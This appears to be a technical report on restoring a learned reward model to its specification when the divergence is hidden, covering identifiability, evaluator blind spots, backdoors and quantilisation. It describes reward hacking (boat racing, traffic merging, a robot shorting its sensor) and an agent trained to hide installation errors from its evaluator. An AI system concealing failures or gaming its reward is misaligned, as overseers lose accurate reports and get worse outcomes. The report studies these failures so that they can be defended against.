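# Restoring a learned reward model to an earlier specification when the divergence cannot be observed

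## What does it mean to restore a reward model to an earlier specification?

A reward model is a learned function that scores the behaviour of an AI system. Developers use it to train that system, called the policy, to behave in ways that score well. They need a learned function because nobody can write a formula for a helpful or honest answer, though most people can tell which of two answers they prefer. The scores should reflect an agreed standard, called the specification, which may be a written document, a set of labels, a hand-written reward, or an earlier reward model.

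A reward model can diverge from its specification because later training data introduces a new bias, someone tampers with the model, or the original training instilled an unintended preference. Restoration means changing the reward model so that its preferences again match the specification. This is hardest when developers suspect a change but have no comparison that shows where it is.

R-hat stands for the reward model's scores, and R-S for the specified reward, which is the scores the specification would give if someone could apply it to every case. A divergence is a difference between R-hat and R-S that changes which behaviour ranks higher. A model whose scores are all ten points too high has not diverged in this sense. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) similarly call a reward misspecified when it fails to preserve the true objective's order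 of preference.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Training starts from pairs of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real pair from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

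The reward model that learns from such records is usually a language model with a small extra component that outputs a single number, as a textbook with the same title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), explains. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the model gives the Ramaphosa answer a score of 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted chance that a person prefers Ramaphosa is 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person chose Ramaphosa, the loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If the person had chosen Zuma, the loss would have been −ln 0.18, or about 1.70, and the training step would have changed the scores much more. Training repeats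 this over many pairs; OpenAI's InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts at this stage.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 0.82, so no number of comparisons could distinguish the two versions. A reward function is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would single it out. Comparisons never identify the absolute level of the scores.

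The policy then trains on the finished reward model. The usual objective is

maximise over π: E[R-hat(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y an answer and π the policy. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for leaving the reference policy π_ref, a fixed earlier policy, normally the language model as it stood before this stage. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another (the shared word "divergence" is a coincidence), and β sets the price of each unit of distance. The penalty matters because a reward model is accurate only around the kind of answers it learned from, and an unrestrained policy soon leaves them.

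This objective has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) sets out:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(R-hat(x, y) / β)

Under the optimal policy, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. A one-point lead multiplies an answer's odds by about 7 at β = 0.5 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula can be used to work out by hand how a given reward would change a policy.

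### What each kind of specification lets one check

A hand-written reward is the easiest specification to check against, because it returns a number for any case whose facts are known, so comparing R-hat with R-S is arithmetic. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) made this comparison for nine flawed rewards across four simulated tasks, training agents on the flawed rewards and scoring them with the true ones. In one traffic task, the true reward favoured short commutes and the flawed one favoured high average speed. Larger policies learned to stop the cars they controlled from merging onto the highway, so that the more numerous cars already there could keep moving. This raised both the average speed and the average commute time. Five of the nine flawed rewards lowered the true reward. The study used hand-written rewards rather than learned ones, and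 the researchers had the true rewards throughout, which someone restoring a reward model often lacks.

If a copy of the earlier reward model survives, developers can score as many answers as they like with both models and list the disagreements. But the earlier model was itself an approximation of what people originally wanted, so developers can't tell from a disagreement alone which model is closer to it. Restoring the earlier model faithfully would also bring back its mistakes.

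Reference data are cases whose labels developers trust to follow the specification. The labels can expose errors on those cases, but they don't cover any others. Extending them to new cases depends on a model's uncertain inference about what the labels have in common.

A written document, such as "prefer accurate answers whatever their tone", applies to every case in principle. But a person or another model has to interpret it to produce a score, so in practice the reward model is checked against that reader's judgment. Wang and colleagues note that when an AI judge supplies the training signal, the signal has the judge's blind spots. Two careful people can also read the same clause differently, in which case a mismatch with one of them is weak evidence against the reward model.

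Hidden divergence is therefore mostly a problem for specifications made of labels or prose, where R-S exists in concept but nobody can compute it on demand.

### Same scores, same behaviour, or as good as clean

The strictest aim would be for R-hat to equal R-S on every case, but comparisons cannot establish this and training does not require it. *Direct Preference Optimization* treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ by a term that depends only on the prompt, and shows that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. Because the term is the same for both answers, it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry difference. In the policy formula, it multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, which the rescaling removes.

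A more sensible aim is for a policy trained on the restored model to act as a policy trained on R-S would. This is usually enough, because reward models are normally used only to train policies. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) make the idea precise in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Data are good enough for a purpose if all the rewards that fit them equally well give the same result for that purpose, so that it doesn't matter which one is learned.

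*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that two reward models can rank every pair of answers alike and still produce different policies, because the penalised objective depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty weight β. Skalse and colleagues add that training in practice often stops short of the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the reward's ranking of all policies, not just the top one. They also prove, for idealised decision problems, that rewards which are interchangeable in one environment can produce completely different policies in another where the same actions have different effects.

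*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the behavioural test. After repairing flawed rewards for simulated traffic, glucose and pandemic tasks, the researchers trained new policies on them from random initialisations. Performance was near-optimal in all three tasks, but in the glucose task it deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. A reward that restores behaviour under some amount of optimisation may therefore fail to do so under more.

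Some uses of a reward model depend on the absolute level of its scores. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) mentions best-of-N sampling and data filtering among the uses outside policy training. Best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring of several answers to one prompt, so it needs only their order. A filter that keeps every answer above the same fixed score for all prompts also needs the right level, and a shift in scores that is harmless in policy training would change which data it keeps.

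Restoration can instead aim for a model as good as the one developers would have had without the corruption. This aim suits cases of tampering, such as a backdoor, which is a hidden change that lets an attacker covertly control a model's behaviour. An attacker can plant a backdoor so well that no feasible test distinguishes the altered model from an honest one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) starts from that result and shows that a defender can sometimes remove such a backdoor without detecting it. The paper covers machine learning models in general, so applying it to reward models is an inference. A model trained without corruption can also have faults, so a restored model can meet this standard and still diverge from the specification.

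### The confident answer

Suppose the specification rewards accuracy alone, so that R-S = a, where a runs from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right). The reward model has learned R-hat = a + 0.5c, where c is 1 for a confident tone and 0 for a hesitant one. The reference data contain only accurate, confident answers (a = 1, c = 1) and inaccurate, hesitant ones (a = 0, c = 0). R-S scores these 1 and 0, and R-hat scores them 1.5 and 0, so the two rewards rank every reference pair the same way.

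Enough repeated, noisy labels could distinguish R-S from R-hat, because under Bradley-Terry R-S predicts that people will choose the accurate answer 73% of the time and R-hat predicts 82%. But the labels could never show where the extra strength came from, because a reward of 1.5a also predicts 82%, and so does 1.5c, which ignores accuracy altogether. Liu and colleagues state the general rule that comparisons identify only those directions in a reward that change the difference in reward between the two answers. Here accuracy and tone always change together, so the data determine only the sum of their weights.

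Suppose a new prompt has two possible answers, one wrong but confident (a = 0, c = 1) and one hesitant but partly right (a = 0.4, c = 0). If the reference policy gives each half the time, the formula for the optimal policy yields the following.

| Reward | Accurate answer chosen, reference pairs | Score, confident and wrong | Score, hesitant and partly right | Share of wrong answers after training, β = 0.5 | Share of wrong answers after training, β = 0.1 |
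|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (R-S) | 73% | 0 | 0.4 | 31% | 2% |
| 1.5a | 82% | 0 | 0.6 | 23% | 0.2% |
| a + 0.5c (R-hat) | 82% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 55% | 73% |
| 1.5c | 82% | 1.5 | 0 | 95% | over 99.9% |

The rewards a and 1.5a give different scores and slightly different policies, but they rank the answers the same way, and changing β would make the policies match. R-hat reverses the ranking, scoring the wrong answer higher by only 0.1 of a point. Yet loosening the penalty raises the share of wrong answers from 55% to 73%, while the same loosening under R-S nearly eliminates them. Regret is the specified reward lost by following the trained policy instead of the best one. The best policy always gives the partly right answer and earns 0.40. At β = 0.1, the policy trained on R-hat earns about 0.11, a regret of 0.29.

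The table also shows why clean training can be a poor standard. A developer who discards R-hat and trains a new model on the reference pairs could get 1.5a, a + 0.5c or 1.5c, since all three fit the labels equally well. Which one they get depends on the starting model and training procedure.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models used in policy training favoured high stated confidence regardless of the quality of the response. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on four sets of questions, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some of the answers. When the hedge came before the correct answer, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. On multiple-choice school mathematics, one of the strongest of the five preferred the hedged correct answer to an unhedged wrong one only 26.5%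 of the time. The researchers judged the models against their own view of how a good reward model should rank answers, so the experiment documents an unwanted preference but does not show that any model had drifted from an earlier state.

### Where the evidence comes from

Research relevant to this problem is spread across several fields. Reward learning researchers study what data can and cannot determine about a reward. Researchers working on backdoor removal study whether a defender can repair a model without finding the fault. In auditing, researchers search a model's behaviour, internals or training data for unintended preferences, and in preference interpretation they try to state in words the standard behind a set of choices. The closest recent work may be *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which leaves a learned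 reward model fixed and edits only the step that turns its internal representations into a reward. But its reward models learn from demonstrations, and the method relies on outside judges who can supply corrections, whereas nobody yet knows what to correct when the divergence is hidden.

This report first covers how a divergence stays hidden, because that largely determines which remedies could work, and whether a repair can fix an error that nobody has located. It then covers the practical approaches, which are reverting to an earlier version, correcting the model with reference data, auditing it, and recovering the specification from whatever remains of it. With all of them, it is hard to know whether the restoration worked, and how much the evidence supports depends on how well we can check this.

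## Why might the divergence be impossible to see?

Developers who suspect that a reward model has diverged would normally collect cases, label them by the specification and look for places where R-hat disagrees. This test can miss a divergence for four reasons. The labels may fit several reward functions equally well. The people who gave the labels may not have seen what the system really did. The test cases may be unlike the ones a trained policy produces. Or the search may need more computation than anyone has. Wrong assumptions about how people choose also change what the labels seem to imply. Labelling many more cases helps with only some of these problems.

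### The data fit several rewards

Skalse and colleagues treat a source of data as a function f, which takes a reward function and returns what a learner would observe if that reward were the true one. If the true reward is R-S, the learner sees f(R-S), and with unlimited data it settles on some reward R′ for which f(R′) = f(R-S). Every reward that meets this condition fits the data perfectly. Their test of whether data are good enough for a purpose then takes a precise form. If g is what the developer wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy, every R′ must satisfy

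f(R′) = f(R-S) implies g(R′) = g(R-S)

Since f(R-S) already stands for an infinite amount of data, more data from the same source can't rule out any more rewards.

For comparisons, they work out exactly which rewards remain. In their set-up a system moves through a series of states, called a trajectory, and earns a reward at each step. People compare trajectories by total reward, with Bradley-Terry noise. If people compare every possible whole trajectory, two kinds of change to the reward stay invisible. One is any change to steps that the system can never reach. The other is potential shaping, which adds

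γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here γ is the discount on later rewards, and Φ assigns a number to each state, with the same number for every starting state. Over a whole trajectory the additions cancel, because the amount a step adds for arriving in a state is the amount the next step subtracts for leaving it. Ignoring the discount, a trajectory through states with Φ values of 0, 5 and 0 gains 5 points and then loses them.

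Neither change affects which policy is best. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) concludes that comparisons of this ideal kind completely determine the optimal policy. So the harmful ambiguity comes from the ways real comparisons fall short of the ideal.

One reason is that the training comparisons may not cover the cases where the divergence matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that Bradley-Terry models identify differences in reward only on the comparisons that the data cover. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons. Suppose a dataset compares poems only with poems and factual answers only with factual answers. Adding ten points to every poem's score would not change how the model ranks any recorded pair. But if a user asks a factual question and the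 policy can reply in verse, the extra ten points determine whether it does.

The confident-answer example has the same problem on a smaller scale, because accuracy and tone always change together in its reference data. A thousand comparisons give the sum of the two weights as 1.5, with a standard error of about 0.08. A hundred thousand reduce the error to about 0.008, but still don't show how the sum is divided between accuracy and tone. Asking people to choose between an accurate, hesitant answer and an inaccurate, confident one does show this. R-S predicts that they will choose the accurate answer 73% of the time, while the reward 1.5a predicts 82%, a + 0.5c predicts 62%, and 1.5c predicts 18%.

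Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if each of two data sources rules out some rewards that the other allows, combining them is strictly more informative than using either alone. They also warn that most sources have similar blind spots within one environment, so gathering data in several environments may help more. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives an example with a reward model that outputs both an average score and a spread for each answer. Comparisons alone can't determine both numbers, but adding labels that say how often a single answer clears each of two fixed thresholds can. If an answer clears a threshold of 0 about 84% of the time and a threshold of 1 half the time, then under the model's bell curve the average and the spread must both be 1.

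A change of environment can also expose a difference that no earlier data could have shown. Suppose an action leads to outcomes A and B equally often. A reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as a reward of 10 for A and −8 for B, so a skilled demonstrator would behave identically under both. If the action later starts leading only to B, it earns 1 under the first reward and −8 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that rewards that are interchangeable in one environment can differ in this way in another, but their proof requires a reward that can depend on the outcome of an action as well as the action itself.

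### The evaluator does not see what happened

Lang and colleagues study evaluators who see only part of what a system does. In their main example, an agent installs software through a user's terminal and the evaluator reads the log. Installing a graphics driver is worth 1 point. The agent can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards, which is worth 10 points if it works and −5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages. Hiding a failure loses the agent a further r points, because the user would rather know about it.

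After a hidden failure, the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after the driver. An evaluator who sees this short log believes with probability p_H that the agent hid a failure, and so values the log at 1 − p_H(5 + r). If the installation has a 50% chance of working, r = 1 and p_H = 0.5, this value is −2.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True value | Value as the evaluator sees it |
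|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

A policy trained on this evaluator's choices learns to hide errors. When the installation is worth trying, this happens whenever p_H is below 5/(5 + r), about 83% here, so even a quite suspicious evaluator can reward concealment.

The paper names two kinds of failure. Let G be the true total reward of a trajectory and G_obs the evaluator's estimate of it. The overestimation error is max(0, G_obs − G) and the underestimation error is max(0, G − G_obs), both averaged over the policy's trajectories. A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if it raises both the overestimation error and its apparent value. Hiding errors is deceptive inflation relative to honest logging because it raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent value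 from 3.5 to 4.5.

A policy overjustifies when it lowers the underestimation error by giving up true value. This occurs in the same example if the installation works only 10% of the time and p_H is 0.9. The best choice is then to stop after the driver, which is worth 1, but the evaluator suspects a hidden failure and values the short log at −4.4. The evaluator correctly values trying the installation with full logging at −2.5. The trained policy therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, because full logging leaves no failure hidden from the evaluator.

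The researchers assume that the state of the system determines what the evaluator sees. They prove that if a policy is best by the evaluator's estimates but not in truth, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly best policy that the evaluator would not rank first.

The proof assumes the learner has unlimited comparisons, so more labels from the same evaluator would not reveal the divergence. The reward model already matches those labels perfectly. If the specification consists of the labels, the model has not diverged from it, and the labels themselves are wrong. But if the specification is a document that requires honest reporting of failures, the model has diverged, and checking it against the labels cannot show this.

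Even a developer who knows exactly what the evaluator believes on seeing each log may not be able to correct fully for the evaluator's limited view. Lang and colleagues show that, with this knowledge, the evaluator's comparisons determine the total reward of each trajectory only up to a constant and a certain kind of change. Such a change must be one that some reward function could produce, and it must average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every possible log. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases equally likely, the comparisons can't distinguish true totals of 11 in both cases from −89 without suppression and 111 with it, since both pairs average 11. The second pair gives the agent a very large incentive to suppress errors.

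The researchers tested this correction with a simulated evaluator in four configurations. Standard training failed in all four, and training that used the evaluator's true beliefs found the best policy in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback did not determine the best policy. In the configuration from the table above, the corrected method still learned to hide errors. These are small examples built to isolate the effect, with an idealised evaluator, so they show how labels can conceal a divergence but not how often this happens. A fuller log removes the cause of the problem, if someone can supply one and has time to read it.

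The learning algorithm's estimate of the environment's hidden states can also be wrong. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a learner that infers these states using an inaccurate model of how the environment changes. The inaccurate model produces wrong beliefs about the states, which distort the features the learner assigns to each trajectory and lead it to learn a wrong reward.

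### A wrong model of how people choose

Inferring a reward from choices requires an assumption about how preferences produce choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people often make mistakes when two answers have similar rewards and almost never when the rewards are far apart. Skalse and colleagues point out that their results depend heavily on this assumption, because the frequency of mistakes shows how large the gap in reward is. Noiseless choices would show only the order of the outcomes, so they could not distinguish rewards of 1, 2 and 2.5 for three outcomes from rewards of 1, 2 and 100. Yet only the second set makes an even gamble between the first and third outcomes better than getting the second for certain.

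If the assumption about noise is slightly wrong, the inferred gaps can be very wrong. Suppose a serious harm is worth −10 and each of several small benefits is worth 2. The labellers follow Bradley-Terry, except that they accidentally pick the wrong answer 2% of the time. When two answers differ only by one benefit, labellers choose the better one 86.6% of the time instead of 88.1%, so the learner infers a gap of 1.86 instead of the true 2. When the answers differ only by the harm, labellers choose the better one 98% of the time instead of 99.995%, so the learner infers a gap of 3.9 instead of the true 10.

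An answer with the harm and three benefits has a true value of −4, but the learned reward scores it at about +1.7. The labellers' accidental mistakes have reversed its ranking against a neutral answer. More comparisons of the same type only make the learner more certain of the wrong numbers. Comparing this answer directly with a neutral one would expose the error at once, since people would choose it about 4% of the time and the learned reward predicts 85%.

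Some wrong assumptions about how rewards lead to behaviour are harmless, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives an exact condition for this when learning from demonstrated behaviour. Let f be the assumed link from rewards to behaviour and g the real one. Learning with f is robust if f(R1) = g(R2) always implies that R1 and R2 are equivalent for the purpose at hand. People may therefore depart from the model as long as they behave as it predicts for some equivalent reward. With comparisons, labellers whose choices reflect exactly half of every true gap would lead the learner to R-S divided by two, which ranks everything correctly. Accidental mistakes don't shrink every gap by the same proportion; they shrink large gaps far more than small ones.

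Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how much a wrong model of the demonstrator can distort the inferred reward, again when learning from demonstrations. They prove that in tasks with continuous actions, for any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the model in every situation, yet the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half the largest possible. The proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, and the researchers think such a match is unlikely in practice.

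Their positive result needs an extra condition, which is that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least some amount k as the reward's parameters change. Then

average squared reward error ≤ (2 / k) · average KL divergence between real and assumed behaviour

With k = 0.5 and a KL divergence of 0.01, the squared error is at most 0.04. Small errors in the model of the person did not cause large errors in the reward in tests on grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, which used simulated biases and real human demonstrations.

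How reassuring this is depends on k. If we apply the same reasoning to Bradley-Terry comparisons, the curvature at a reward gap of 10 is only about 0.00005, so the bound guarantees almost nothing there. A specification often matters most at large gaps, because they separate acceptable answers from dangerous ones.

An algorithm that favours simple explanations and learns both people's preferences and their mistakes from the same behaviour will always have degenerate solutions available. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) attributes this theoretical result to Armstrong and Mindermann. It also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the person led to large reward errors and a more accurate model reduced them. According to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective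 Problems* (2026), identifiability is better under a model in which people judge behaviour by its regret than under one in which they add up the rewards they see.

### Test cases miss where the trained policy goes

Even with correct labels, a test measures an average over the audit distribution, the cases on which developers test the model. Training then changes how often each case occurs. Suppose 99.9% of the reference policy's answers to a prompt are ordinary, and both R-S and R-hat score them 0.5. The other 0.1% cite invented sources, and R-S scores these 0 but R-hat scores them 1.5. R-hat's average error on the reference policy's answers is 0.0015, which looks excellent. The formula for the optimal policy gives the following.

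| | Reference policy | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers with invented sources | 0.1% | 0.7% | 96% |
| Average error of R-hat | 0.0015 | 0.011 | 1.43 |
| Average specified reward | 0.4995 | 0.496 | 0.022 |

The best policy would earn 0.5, so at β = 0.1 the regret is about 0.48, nearly the largest possible. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues) calls this combination of low test error and high regret an error-regret mismatch.

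Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyse the condition that prevents it, which they call coverage. Let C be the largest value of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), which is how many times more often the trained policy gives an answer than the reference policy does. Then

average error under π ≤ C · average error under π_ref

In the example, C is about 957 at β = 0.1, and 957 × 0.0015 gives the 1.43 in the table. A low test error therefore offers protection only if C is small.

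On the penalised objective, the trained policy falls short of any rival policy by at most the average error in R-hat under the rival plus the average error under the trained policy. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the second average is hard to control because the errors in R-hat and the policy it produces both depend on the same training data. If R-hat happens to overrate some answers because of that data, training makes those answers more common.

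Song and colleagues calculate that C can grow exponentially with the distance the KL penalty allows, so the penalty may not keep C small. In the example, the trained policy is only 6.4 units of KL from the reference policy, but the chi-squared divergence, which is more sensitive to large ratios, is about 914. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. In their experiments, it was less sensitive to the choice of penalty weight and often achieved a higher true reward. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also has to assume good coverage near the reference policy to derive a performance guarantee from a small error on pairs of reference answers.

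The same gap between testing and training appears in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. A proxy reward must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy then earns less true reward than the base policy did. In the traffic task described earlier, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes under normal driving, but not once training rewards speed directly. Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in simulations of traffic, pandemic and glucose control, and in a language model trained on human feedback.

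An earlier definition, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), counts a proxy as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order. Laidlaw and colleagues object that essentially only a rescaled copy of the true reward passes this test. Their objection is reasonable, at least for restoration, because a standard that almost every learned reward fails can't help developers decide which divergences need repair.

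Public benchmarks have a similar weakness. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models' accuracy with how much the policies trained on them improved. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a standard benchmark, predicted improvement much less well than accuracy on the prompts used for policy training, and reward models that scored higher on the benchmark tended to produce worse policies. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model ranks answers correctly but gives the current policy's answers nearly equal scores. The same reward model can also suit one starting policy and not another.

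More testing of the same kind helps, but slowly. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 reference answers has a 37% chance of containing no invented sources. If the bad answers were one in a billion, random sampling would almost never find them. Yet training at β = 0.1 would make them about as common as ordinary answers if their reward were only 2.1 points higher. Sampling from the trained policy would then find them almost immediately, but someone has to train that policy first. A new policy trained after a correction may also favor different answers, which is one reason a clean test cannot certify the correction.

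### Finding the error takes too much computation

No feasible test can find an error hidden by the undetectable backdoors described earlier. The 2022 proof that such backdoors exist relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. In a simpler case, a reward model might add ten points to any answer containing one particular 128-bit code. A tester trying a billion codes a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

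Applying the proof to reward models is an inference, though a natural one, and the proof concerns deliberate tampering. An accidental bias is unlikely to be so well hidden, and the other causes are probably more important for most reward models.

In the table below, "more data" means more cases of the kind the developers already have, and a "better-placed look" means a case or a view that exposes the error.

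| Why the divergence is hidden | Would more data reveal it? | Would a better-placed look reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The data fit several rewards | No | Yes, a comparison on which those rewards disagree |
| The evaluator does not see what happened | No | Yes, a view of the missing events |
| The model of human choice is wrong | No, if the wrong model can still fit the choices | Often, a comparison that combines features seen only separately |
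| Test cases miss where the policy goes | Yes, but very slowly if the bad cases are rare | Yes, answers from the trained policy |
| Detection is computationally infeasible | No | No, not with any feasible test |

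## Can an error be removed without being found?

If no feasible test can expose a divergence, a repair has to work without knowing where the error lies. Whether such a repair can work depends on what developers may assume about the error and the specification. If they can assume nothing, no method of repair is reliable.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved a version of this for agents that learn from rewards. Each state the agent visits has a true reward between 0 and 1, but a corruption function may alter the reward before the agent observes it. The true reward corresponds to R-S and the observed reward to R-hat. The paper is about agents rather than reward models, so applying it to restoration is an inference.

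Their no-free-lunch theorem supposes that any true reward and any corruption are possible. Every policy π then satisfies

worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ · worst-case regret of the worst policy

So even the cleverest agent can at best halve the regret of the worst one.

Their example is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives the maximum reading. Suppose the sensor reads 1 when the robot showers and 0.6 when it bakes cakes. If the shower reading is wrong, the true rewards might be 0 for showering and 0.6 for baking. The proof pairs this world with a second one, in which every true reward is one minus its old value and the corruption changes so that the sensor readings stay the same. In the second world, showering is really worth 1 and baking is worth 0.4, which the sensor reads as 0.6.

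| What the robot does | True reward if the shower reading is wrong | True reward if the cake reading is wrong | Larger of the two regrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands in the shower | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Bakes cakes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Spends half its time on each | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The readings are the same in both worlds, so the robot behaves the same way in both. Whatever it does, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. An agent that knew which world it was in would earn 0.6 in one and 1 in the other, or 1.6 in total. The robot's two regrets therefore add up to 0.6, so at least one is 0.3 or more. The general proof applies this argument to the world where the best and worst policies are furthest apart.

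A developer who has only R-hat is in the same position. If R-hat gives confident answers a bonus, the bonus may be an error, or the specification may reward confidence. More scores from R-hat can't show which is true, so the developer needs an assumption about how R-hat relates to R-S.

Everitt and colleagues assume that at most q states are corrupt, and that designers may have made some other states safe. They do not assume that the observed reward is always close to the true one, because all of their examples violate that assumption. In a boat-racing game, for instance, an agent learned to earn a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, even though it lost every race.

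This assumption is not enough on its own. The researchers consider an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. They make its task easier by letting it reach and stay in any state and by making high rewards common. Even when at most two states are corrupt, the agent's worst-case regret can approach 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states not known to be safe. With 100 such states, this bound is 0.99, and the maximum possible regret is 1. The agent explores every state and settles in the one that looks best, but none of its observations show whether that state is corrupt.

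### Cross-checking the reward, or relying on it less

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns the reward of a state only by visiting it, so it has no other evidence to check an inflated reading against. Everitt and colleagues call feedback decoupled if the agent can also learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state. The robot might hear about the shower from people in the kitchen and the hall as well as from its sensor in the shower. If at most one of these three places corrupts the report, at least two reports are correct, and the robot can go with the majority.

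The agent can learn the true reward of every state without working out which states are corrupt if it can observe each one either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. An observation from a safe state is always right. Among more than 2q observations, at most q are wrong and all the others agree, so the majority is right.

Whether this condition holds depends on the source of information. The researchers think careful human evaluations in a safe laboratory could meet it, as could stories, which can describe any situation and reach the agent in many places. Watching a person act is less reliable, because actions mostly show how the person values the states within reach. In one of the researchers' examples, the agent misperceives the human's actions in one of two states, wrongly concludes that the human prefers that state, and stays there with the maximum regret.

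For reward models, the nearest equivalent is probably to score each answer with several independently built models. If at most two of five models are corrupt, the median score lies within the range of the uncorrupted models' scores. But the theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it makes an observation, not on what it is observing, whereas a preference for confident answers depends on the answer. If all five models learned from people with that preference, they will all overrate the same answers, and the median score for those answers will be too high.

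When cross-checking is impossible, Everitt and colleagues turn to quantilisation, an idea from Jessica Taylor. A quantilising agent chooses at random among all the states whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, instead of taking the highest. Suppose that a share c of states is corrupt, and that at least a share 1 − δ of states reaches the threshold. The chance of choosing a corrupt state is then at most c / (1 − δ), and so

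average true reward ≥ δ · (1 − c / (1 − δ))

The best threshold δ is 1 − √c, where c is the fraction of states that are corrupt. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, δ is about 0.968. At least 3.2% of states reach this threshold, so at most 3.2% of the agent's choices are corrupt, and its reward is at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94. Its regret is therefore at most about 0.06, while an agent that takes the highest reading can have a regret close to 1.

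This guarantee needs many good states. The experiments testing it used small grids with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and one to four good tiles worth 0.9. With four good tiles, a standard learning agent earned an average true reward of 0.009, and a quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 earned 0.77. With one good tile and the same threshold, the quantilising agent earned only 0.05.

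In the earlier example, training at β = 0.1 raised the share of answers with invented sources, which R-hat overrates, from 0.1% to 96%. If developers instead choose at random from the 1% of the reference policy's answers that R-hat ranks highest, invented sources appear in only 10% of the chosen answers, and the average specified reward is 0.45, compared with 0.022 after that training. This method cannot make any answer more than 100 times as common as it was, so the coverage ratio C cannot exceed 100.

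Quantilisation limits the harm from an error but leaves the error in place. R-hat still scores the invented sources too highly, and the next developer who fully optimises a model against it will get a model that invents sources.

### Self-correction

Goldwasser and colleagues show that a defender can sometimes remove the error without finding it. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there were none. Their method builds on self-correction, a technique computer scientists developed in the 1980s and 1990s for programs that are usually right.

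Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, which means that results wrap around at n as hours do on a clock. It gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y without relying on P's answer to that particular sum, choose a random number u and make three calls:

1. Use P to compute x + u.
2. Use P to compute y − u.
3. Use P to add the two results.

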